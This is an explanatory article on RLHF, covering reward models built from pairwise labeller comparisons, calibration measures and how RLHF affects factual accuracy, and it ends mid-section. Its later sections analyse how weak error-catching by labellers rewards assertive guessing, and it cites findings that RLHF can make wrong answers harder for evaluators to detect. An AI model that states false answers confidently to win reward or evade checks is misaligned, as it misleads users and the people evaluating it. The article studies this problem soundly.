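# Reward models from pairwise human comparisons, and what RLHF does to factual accuracy and calibration

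## The training stages and the measures of factual calibration

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Paid workers, called labellers, read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a single number, and the language model then trains to produce answers that earn high numbers. RLHF helps turn a program that continues text into an assistant that does what people ask. It is harder to tell whether it also makes the assistant more reliable about facts, because labellers can prefer a false answer and because reliability has two parts, accuracy and calibration, that can change separately. Accuracy is how often the answers are right, and calibration is how closely the confidence attached to an answer matches its chance of being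 right.

### One question through the training stages

Take the question of when the Tay Bridge collapsed. This Scottish railway bridge opened in 1878 and fell in a storm in December 1879, so texts about it carry both years and 1878 is the natural mistake. (The probabilities and scores that follow are invented.)

In pretraining, the first stage, the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, by training on an enormous quantity of text. After the words "The Tay Bridge collapsed in", it might assign a probability of 55% to 1879, 30% to 1878, and the rest to other years. The model learns most of what it will know about such facts at this stage. But it has only been trained to continue documents, so it may well follow a bare question with more quiz questions instead of an answer.

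Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model the form of a reply. Labellers write full answers, called demonstrations (such as "The Tay Bridge collapsed on 28 December 1879"), and training raises the probability of each token in them, given the tokens before it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage of training InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. That is far too few to cover the world's facts, so the model presumably applies the manner of the demonstrations to new questions more than their content.

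Next, the fine-tuned model produces several answers to one prompt and labellers compare them. Suppose the prompt asks when the Tay Bridge collapsed. One answer is "1879" and another is "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1878, only months after it opened, when a gale brought down the central spans under a passing train." A labeller who looks up the date picks the short answer, but one in a hurry may well pick the long one because it is fuller and mostly true. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at a time because a ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking yields between 6 and 36.

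To build the reward model, developers usually start from the SFT model and replace its last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model to score the preferred answer above the other. If hurried labellers were in the majority, the long answer might end up at 1.4 and the short one at 0.6. The 1.4 would reflect both the wrong year and the vivid detail, without separating their effects. The reward model also scores answers that no labeller ever saw, so if it learned to reward circumstantial detail in answers about cookery, it can also reward such detail in answers about bridges.

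In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, receives prompts without answers (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). It samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of an earlier version of itself. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave the reward to the whole text once it was finished, as did InstructGPT's training. The score therefore doesn't single out the token "1878" as an error. With scores of 1.4 and 0.6, reinforcement learning makes the wrong year more likely than it was after pretraining. If careful labelling reverses the scores, the wrong year becomes less likely. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the updated policy's answers and repeat the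 process. The procedure itself never consults a record of the facts. Factual information comes from the pretraining text, the people who write the demonstrations, and labellers who check the answers.

People used comparisons as a form of measurement long before language models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone considered qualities with no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He noted that one observer judges the same pair differently on different occasions, and he used this inconsistency to build a scale, converting the share of judgements favouring one specimen into a distance. Bradley and Terry published a similar model in 1952, in which each item has a worth and the odds of choosing one item over another equal the ratio of their worths. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley traces his interest to sensory testing, such as judges comparing pork roasts,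 and credits Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929. Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). People compared one- to two-second clips of Atari play and simulated robots, and a network that predicted their choices supplied the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, though their labellers chose the best of four continuations rather than comparing pairs. Stiennon and colleagues used pairs for summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues extended the task to the varied requests that customers sent to OpenAI.

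### What "more factual" can mean

Greater factual accuracy can mean more right answers or fewer false statements. These measures can differ because a model can decline to answer. For example, a model might answer 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. After further training, it declines 35 of them, 30 that it previously got wrong and 5 that it got right. Its right answers fall from 60 to 55, and its false statements from 40 to 10. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false statement does.

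When Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT, they measured truthfulness, meaning whether statements about the world are true. They didn't measure honesty because that would require comparing the output with what the model "believes". One of their two measures counted invented content in tasks where the prompt already holds the needed information, such as summarization. The other was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They reported TruthfulQA results for truthfulness alone and for truthfulness together with informativeness. The distinction matters because an answer like "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative.

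The remaining two meanings concern confidence. Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model gives to its possible answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of its token probabilities,

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T,$$

with T the number of tokens in the answer and each factor the probability of one token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Long answers get small products for no reason except their length, so researchers often take the T-th root. If the model puts 55% on "1879", and answers with 55% behind them are right 55% of the time, its token confidence is calibrated.

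Stated confidence is the confidence a model expresses in words, such as "I'm 80% sure it was 1879", a hedge, or a refusal to answer. Most users see only this kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that either kind of confidence can be well calibrated while the other is not, so a claim that training helped or hurt calibration needs to specify which kind.

Abstaining is a coarse way for a model to state its confidence, and a scoring rule sets how confident it should be before it answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) gave small open-weight models +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average, which is better than passing only when p exceeds two thirds. A model that reports 90% confidence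 should therefore answer. When the models had reported confidence of 90% or higher, they still passed 26.8% of the time, so a model's reported confidence and its choice to pass can contradict each other.

### Three measures on ten answers

The usual measures are calculated from each answer's confidence, between 0 and 1, and its verdict, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The table below lists ten invented answers, with the squared difference between confidence and verdict in the last column.

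| Question | Answer | Confidence | Verdict | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Mongolia | Ulaanbaatar | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Symbol for tungsten | W | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Year the Tay Bridge fell | 1878 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Largest lake in Africa | Victoria | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Year of the Battle of Lepanto | 1571 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
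| Capital of Kazakhstan | Almaty | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Composer of *The Planets* | Elgar | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Second-highest mountain in Africa | Meru | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Kepler's birthplace | Prague | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

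$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

The four answers at 0.9 are right 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The four at 0.6 are right half the time, a gap of 0.10, and the two at 0.3 are never right, a gap of 0.30. So ECE = 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.16, where zero would be perfect. The figure depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Ghosh and colleagues got 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten for the same confidence signal on the same data.

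The Brier score is the mean of the last column, 2.06/10 = 0.206, and again lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probability is the best one to state. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

and only q = p brings the first term to zero.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence numbers, not their size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with half credit for ties, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. Each right answer at 0.9 beats four wrong ones and ties with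 the Tay Bridge answer, for 4.5 points. Each right answer at 0.6 beats the two wrong ones at 0.3 and ties with two more, for 3 points. The total is 3 × 4.5 + 2 × 3 = 19.5, so AUROC is 19.5/25 = 0.78.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it cannot detect whether they are too high or too low overall. Halving every confidence in the table leaves AUROC at 0.78 but raises ECE from 0.16 to 0.23.

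The Brier score depends on both properties, and a decomposition from weather forecasting, which Ghosh and colleagues use, separates them. The score equals a calibration term, minus a resolution term (how far accuracy in the bins departs from overall accuracy), plus a task uncertainty term, which is overall accuracy times one minus overall accuracy. For the ten answers, this gives 0.031 − 0.075 + 0.250 = 0.206.

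### How ECE can mislead

Now let a model state 90% every time and be right nine times out of ten. All its answers sit in one bin, where confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.9, so ECE is zero. Yet the one wrong answer carries the same 90% as the nine right ones. All nine right–wrong pairs are ties and AUROC is 0.5. A user who wanted to know which answer to double-check would learn nothing. Compare a second model with the same nine right answers and the same mistake, which states 98% on the right ones and 30% on the wrong one:

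| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on all ten answers | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 on the nine right, 0.30 on the wrong one | 0.048 | 0.009 | 1.0 |

The second model has the worse ECE, but it is obviously the better model and has the better Brier score. The Brier score also needs careful reading. The uninformative model's 0.090 looks far better than the 0.206 of the ten answers above only because the model could answer most of its questions. Its calibration and resolution terms are both zero, so the whole 0.090 is task uncertainty, 0.9 × 0.1.

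In practice, one confidence signal can have a lower ECE than another and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports a case where a model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56. A signal from inside the same model, on the same answers, had a worse ECE of 0.053 but an AUROC of 0.95. Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this in text. They compared stated confidence with sampling agreement, which is how consistently a model gives the same answer when it tries a question repeatedly. On 842 test questions, agreement had about twice the ECE of stated confidence, but also twice the resolution and a better Brier score.

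A second problem with comparing ECE before and after training is that it can fall simply because the model has become more accurate. Language models often state confidences near the top of the scale. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues, 13,121 of 15,000 numerical confidences were 90 or higher. When a model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE formula reduces to average confidence minus accuracy, which for the ten answers is 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. Any gain in accuracy then lowers the ECE by the same amount if average confidence stays the same.

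Suppose a model states its confidence in each answer as either 99% or 90%. It states 99% for 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and these rates stay fixed while its accuracy changes.

| Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.945 | 0.445 | 0.441 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.949 | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.952 | 0.052 | 0.091 | 0.60 |

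ECE falls by almost nine tenths, but the model's confidence predicts its mistakes no better than before. The Brier score also improves. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) derives the general result that a model that always states confidence q has a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q) at accuracy a, which falls as accuracy rises whenever q is above one half. Likewise, ECE can rise when accuracy falls and confidence barely changes. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), stated confidence was nearly constant. ECE was roughly 0.02 to 0.12 in most conditions but jumped to 0.65 on images with severely reduced light, where accuracy collapsed.

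A drop in ECE after RLHF is therefore weak evidence unless accuracy and AUROC are reported with it. If accuracy rose and AUROC did not change, the model gives more correct answers, but its confidence is no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. If ECE changed and accuracy did not, the model's confidence changed. Developers seldom publish the figures needed to distinguish these cases. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found dozens of benchmark results in each and no calibration figures in any, though they allow that they may have missed isolated cases.

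## Why labellers compare answers instead of writing them

Labellers in RLHF usually rank answers without scoring them, and the reward model is trained to assign scores that fit many of these rankings at once. The single number that people often call "scalar feedback" therefore usually comes from the reward model, not from a labeller. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of absolute scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some tasks and equally useful for learning what people wanted.

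Feedback can take forms other than a simple choice between two answers. Labellers for Anthropic's early Claude models marked each pair on an eight-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better", with no option for a tie. Some products collect only a thumbs up or down on one answer. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone still keeps any ratings separate and trains on pairs labelled only "chosen" and "rejected", so strong and slight preferences count the same.

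### Comparisons against numerical ratings

A score looks like the better bargain. One score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values where a comparison takes two, and anyone who has scores can sort them into an order afterwards. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, checked whether orders made from scores are as good as orders that people give directly. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, and chance decided whether a worker entered numbers or chose the larger of two items. The expanded version of the work, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives these results:

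| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
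| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

(Taglines and search results have no right answer, so "error" there means how often workers disagreed.)

Comparing was faster than scoring in all seven tasks and less error-prone in six. If people compared two circles by estimating each area and subtracting, scores would have produced equally good orders, so they presumably do something else. The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The times are for a whole task, and the comparison version put the same questions into pairs, so workers may have finished sooner because they had fewer responses to give. The error rates also differ between versions, with the 2014 version giving an error of 46% for scored distances, not 20%.

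Less noise per judgement does not settle the matter, because each comparison also holds less information. Suppose workers make n judgements about d items. With scores, each item gets n/d of them, and the average squared error of its estimated quality is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n},$$

where σ_c is the typical size of the error in one score. With comparisons, Shah and colleagues showed that the best achievable error grows and shrinks with d and n in the same way, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise in a comparison and on how far apart the items are. A larger budget therefore doesn't change which method wins. Their bounds are too loose to say where the crossing point lies, so they recommend trying both methods first on a few questions with known answers. When they pooled the judgements of five workers at a time, comparisons gave the smaller squared error for distances and piano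 notes, and scores won very narrowly for spelling mistakes, where the two kinds of judgement had been almost equally noisy.

Translation is closer to what labellers do in RLHF, and there the evidence slightly favours ratings over comparisons. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 students rate 800 machine translations from German on a five-point scale, while 14 others judged the same translations in 400 pairs. They measured agreement between students with Krippendorff's α, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for comparisons. Agreement on ratings rose to 0.28 after they adjusted for each rater's habits (some people never give a 5), an adjustment that doesn't exist for comparisons. Students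 were somewhat more consistent with their own earlier judgements when comparing (0.51) than when rating (0.40), but with so few people the gap could be chance.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. The ratings model tracked translation quality better, though neither tracked it well. It also improved a translation system more. The system started at 27.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and reached 28.1 with the ratings model and 27.8 with the comparison model.

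Comparisons are not clearly more reliable than ratings. People can probably use a scale with five labelled points more consistently than one from 0 to 100, and correcting for a person's rating habits requires many ratings from that person. Comparisons don't need this correction, which is convenient when the workforce is large and keeps changing. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticized researchers for promoting pairwise preferences for summarization without evaluating their reliability. This is a little unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who found that their labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. But those figures don't show that ratings would have been less reliable.

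### What a comparison saves

Demonstrations, which labellers write themselves, are expensive. Comparing answers takes less time and skill, and a reward model trained on the comparisons can then score many new answers.

The best documented times come from work on games and robots by Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare two clips. The 700 comparisons used for a simulated robot therefore took about 35 to 58 minutes, and whole experiments took between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. These figures don't apply to text, because reading two answers takes longer than watching two short clips, and checking them takes longer still.

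Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but not produce it. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback, although no person could have steered its joints through one. Lambert makes the same point about writing, where people can tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

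Comparing answers saves labellers less work when the question is factual. To choose between "1879" and "1878" as the year the Tay Bridge fell, a labeller has to look up the date, just as they would to write the answer themselves, so they save only the time spent writing. They can save much more time by skipping the search and judging by feel, but then they may choose the wrong date.

The greatest saving comes from reusing the labellers' judgments. Reinforcement learning uses far more answers than people could read, and a reward model can score them all. If computing were free, the reward model would save effort as soon as the policy produced more answers than the labellers had compared. Kreutzer and colleagues measured something like this gain. Training the translation system directly on the 800 rated translations brought it to 27.5 BLEU, while using a reward model fitted to those ratings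 to score new translations brought it to 28.1. (The reward model had also trained on 90,000 automatically scored translations, so the ratings don't account for the whole gain.) Demonstrations are also reusable in a sense, since a model that imitates them can answer new prompts, but they provide no way to evaluate those answers.

InstructGPT's training data reflects this division of labour. It included about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations and about 33,000 for rankings, and the rankings make between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. They had even more demonstrations, 123,169 after filtering, but these were free because the Reddit users who wrote the posts had also summarised them.

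So cost cannot have been their reason for using comparisons. They objected to imitation itself. Training on demonstrations rewards a model for matching the text, good or bad, and doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. Labellers can make that distinction when they compare answers. Training on comparisons can also make a model better than the people it learned from. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained only to imitate.

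Recent prices are hard to find. Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of post-training. He puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000. The data arrives in batches, and much of the first batches is discarded while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. Some developers get labels for free, without labellers, where they can determine the ranking themselves. For example, they rank a correct solution to a mathematics problem above an incorrect one, and an answer written under the instruction "respond in all lowercase" above one written without it.

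Some researchers try to reduce the number of labels they need. *RewardUQ* (2026) still describes good human preference data as expensive, and reviews methods that send labellers the pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. Christiano and colleagues tried a version of this in 2017, choosing the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differed most, and in some tasks it made the results worse.

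### How much a comparison can teach

A choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information. A ranking of several answers carries more, but less than one bit per comparison, because some comparisons follow from others. For example, a full ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, most of which follow from the rest. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits.

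Mistakes reduce the figure sharply. If a labeller picks the truly better answer with probability a, and either answer was equally likely to be the better one, a comparison carries

$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits. Take the 77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues reported, and pretend that the researchers were always right. Then each comparison is worth about 0.22 bits.

A demonstration can carry far more information than a comparison. If a model gives the right answer probability p, showing it that answer provides −log₂ p bits. That is only 0.9 bits for the year the Tay Bridge collapsed, since the model already gives 1879 a probability of 55%, but 10 bits for an obscure fact to which it gives one chance in a thousand. Comparisons can barely help with the obscure fact, because the labeller sees only what the model produces, and the right answer would appear in about one pair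 in 500. In the other 499, the labeller can only say which wrong answer is less bad.

A rough break-even calculation puts these bits against money. All the times and rates of pay below are assumptions.

| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Time (assumed) | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Pay per hour (assumed) | $40 | $20 |
| Cost (calculated) | $10 | $1 |
| Information about the fact (calculated) | −log₂ p bits | 0.22 bits at most |

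Ten comparisons take as long as one demonstration and together provide at most 2.2 bits. The demonstration provides more than that only when p is below about 22%. Suppose that checking the fact lengthens each comparison to 8 minutes without changing its accuracy. Four comparisons then take slightly longer than a demonstration, and the value of p at which the two methods provide equal information per minute rises to about 56%. For the Tay Bridge, where p is 55%, the two would be almost equal.

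The calculation understates the value of comparisons because it omits whatever the reward model carries over to questions no labeller saw. It also counts only the date in a demonstration. The full sentence contains many more bits, but they mostly concern wording. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, notes that imitation penalises a model for phrasing a correct answer in its own way, though he doesn't think this matters much because imitation works well in practice. Even allowing for both omissions, comparisons are good for choosing among things a model can already say, but a fact it lacks has to come from another source.

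### How demonstrations can teach a model to make things up

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the development of ChatGPT, argued in a lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 that using demonstrations to supply missing facts can backfire. Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* presents the lecture as a podcast, and The Decoder summarised it.

Schulman pictured the facts a model picks up in pretraining as a graph stored in the network, and fine-tuning as learning a small function that reads from it. Suppose a demonstration answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". The fact is already in the graph, so the model learns to report what is there. Another demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If that film is missing from the graph, this correct answer trains the model to guess a plausible title. Demonstrations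 with wrong answers to questions the model could have got right can also train it to withhold what it knows. The writer can't avoid either problem because the writer doesn't know what is in the graph.

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, puts the same problem in terms of probability. Let h be something the writer knows and the model does not, and let x be the text the writer produces. The model sees x without h, so its best imitation is

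$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a guess at h and then writing as if the guess had been observed. In the Tay Bridge example, h is the date the writer looked up. A model that assigns 55% probability to 1879 and 30% to 1878 will give 1879 in 55% of its answers and 1878 in 30%, each time in the tone of someone who has just checked. A perfect imitator's token confidence can be exactly right, since it puts 55% on a date that has a 55% chance of being right. But its stated confidence is too high, because its words copy the certainty of a person with better information.

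Feedback on the model's own answers could, in principle, correct this. Goldberg argues that imitation only shows a model what to say, whereas reinforcement learning can also penalise wrong answers. If invented answers consistently score badly, the model does better by answering from its stored knowledge and abstaining otherwise. He limits the argument to questions the model must answer from memory, because when the prompt contains the text to summarise or translate, the writer and the model have the same information.

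A reader of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning also changes the network's stored facts, so a demonstration about "Solo" makes "Solo" more probable next time, which is what one would want. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They sampled a pretrained model's answers to factual questions to find which it could already answer correctly, then fine-tuned copies on mixtures with different shares of unknown facts. The models learned the unknown facts, but much more slowly than they learned to answer with facts they already had. Their accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts they learned. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because the models had learned few of the unknown facts by then. Demonstrations can therefore add a fact, as the reader said, but this does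 some harm, as Schulman argued.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that when a question is outside what a model knows, its answer tends to resemble the answers given to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. If those answers are confident, the model answers confidently. When the researchers replaced them with "I don't know", the model tended to say that instead.

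This supports Schulman's diagnosis but weakens the stronger conclusion Goldberg draws from it, that developers "must" use reinforcement learning for such questions. Demonstrations can teach a model to abstain if someone first finds out what it knows, for example by sampling its answers. Schulman wanted the training data to include demonstrations of uncertainty, and wanted to use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it. Goldberg agrees that some demonstrations are necessary, because training can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. He also warns that either method can produce a model that says it too often.

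Reinforcement learning, for its part, only helps if the reward goes down when an answer is false. Take the scoring rule from the previous section, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass, and let labellers catch only a fraction c of wrong answers. They score the rest as right. (Real labellers compare, so this is a simplification.) A model that is right with probability p then earns, on average,

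$$p + (1-p)\bigl[(1-c) - 2c\bigr] = 1 - 3c(1-p)$$

by answering. If labellers catch every error, answering pays only when p exceeds two thirds, as before. If they catch half, it pays above one third. If they catch fewer than a third, it pays even at p = 0, so a model that is certain to be wrong should still answer. The reward would then be teaching the very habit that it was supposed to cure.

In The Decoder's account of the lecture, Schulman said that RLHF relied on what people find convincing, "what sounds right", and that labellers often lacked the information to check a statement. He also thought that a reward model trained on rankings gives too little information about how much better or more correct one answer is, which a model would need in order to learn when to stop guessing. Labellers have to find an error before the reward can penalise it, which is even harder when the error is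 a single false sentence in a long answer or one bug in a hundred lines of code.

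## Getting labellers to judge facts

The task developers give labellers partly determines how many false statements they find. A labeller who has 90 seconds, no search engine and instructions to reward helpfulness will probably approve errors that they would catch with more time and a source to consult.

### The labelling task

Developers start by choosing prompts. In HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects users' votes on answers to whatever they ask (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). People often ask a factual question because they don't know the answer, so their vote may be weak evidence of which answer is right.

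One or more models then write the answers. Suppose one model answers the Tay Bridge question twice, giving the right year with probability p = 0.55 each time. The chance that exactly one of the two answers is right is

$$2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45 = 49.5\%.$$

Both answers are right in about 30% of pairs and both are wrong in about 20%, so in those pairs the labeller has to choose on other grounds, such as style. If the model gets a fact right 95% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. Comparisons therefore provide the most information about facts that the model gets right about half the time. Taking the answers from two different models, as Chatbot Arena usually does, helps only if the models give different answers about the fact.

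Written instructions tell labellers what to do when truth conflicts with helpfulness or style. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The reward model was therefore trained on comparisons in which labellers could follow their instructions and still prefer a helpful answer with a mistake in it. Outsiders rarely see such instructions. Lambert notes that OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, but he recovered a copy.

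The order of the instructions matters too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of workers to score answers by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group first checked each answer against a list of errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and then gave an overall score. The second group's scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely. A developer who wants labellers to mark down false statements can therefore ask them to check the facts before they choose.

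The form may also let labellers declare a tie, as Chatbot Arena does, or say that they cannot judge. A tie means the labeller finds the two answers about equally good, whereas "cannot judge" gives no information about their quality and suggests sending the pair to someone better informed. If the form offers neither option, a labeller who doesn't know when the bridge fell has to guess a year, and the dataset records the guess in the same way as a checked answer. According to *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), survey researchers have found that adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changes the distribution of responses.

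Labellers' pay gives a rough idea of how long they spend on each pair. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 per pair for overall scores and £0.60 per pair for error checks, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. That works out at less than 83 seconds per pair for the scores and less than 2 minutes 46 seconds for the checks. For the checks, a worker had to read a prompt, which could include a whole news article, then read two answers and check each one for seven kinds of error. Few people could look up many facts in that time.

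Developers can check whether labellers are paying attention by mixing in hidden test pairs. Hosking and colleagues included pairs in which one answer belonged to a different prompt, and workers rated that answer lower over 97% of the time. This shows that the workers read the answers, but people can spot an irrelevant answer without checking any facts.

A test of fact-checking needs two answers that are identical except for one false detail, such as 1878 in place of 1879. A labeller who notices the error picks the right answer, and one who doesn't has to guess. If d is the share of errors a labeller notices and a is the share of test pairs they get right, then

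$$a = d + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = 2a - 1.$$

If labellers guess whenever they miss an error, one who gets 80% of the pairs right has noticed only 60% of the errors. For one person, this estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points after 50 test pairs, so it is better for judging a workforce than for deciding whether to dismiss an individual. The two answers must be identical apart from the error, or labellers who miss it will choose by style instead of guessing.

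### Errors in confident answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, or no such instruction. Workers then marked which answers contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

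| Style of answer | Answers marked false by workers | Answers found false by researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The workers ranked the two styles in the wrong order, marking cautious answers as false more than three times as often as assertive ones. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of assertive answers and 12.5% of cautious ones. That difference could be partly chance, since the 300 answers were split among five styles, or about 60 each. The researchers also knew what they were studying, which could have biased their judgements. But neither point can plausibly explain why the workers marked only 2.2% of assertive answers as false when the researchers found errors in 24.6% of them.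 The cautious answers did better partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

The last column gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors that workers caught, because some of their marks may have been mistaken. Under the scoring rule from the previous section, a pass earns 0 and an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 1 − 3c on average, where c is the share of errors caught. Using the figures in that column, such an answer earns about −0.7 if it is cautious, which is worse than passing, and about +0.7 if it is assertive. The model therefore scores highest by answering assertively, even when the answer is certain to be wrong.

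Labellers may penalise passing more than this rule assumes. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues compared the overall scores from one group of workers with the errors that a different group marked in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, presumably in part because the scorers hadn't looked for them. If labellers treat "I don't know" as a refusal, a model scores higher by guessing.

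Workers also let their general impression of an answer affect their judgement of its facts. They marked the answers written for other prompts as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Wen and colleagues (2024) later found that RLHF can make wrong answers harder for evaluators to catch.

### Labellers' dislike of hedging

Since assertive answers escape scrutiny, one might expect labellers to like phrases such as "I'm 100% certain". Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that they don't. They counted expressions of certainty and hedges in the chosen and rejected texts of four datasets that had been used to train a public reward model:

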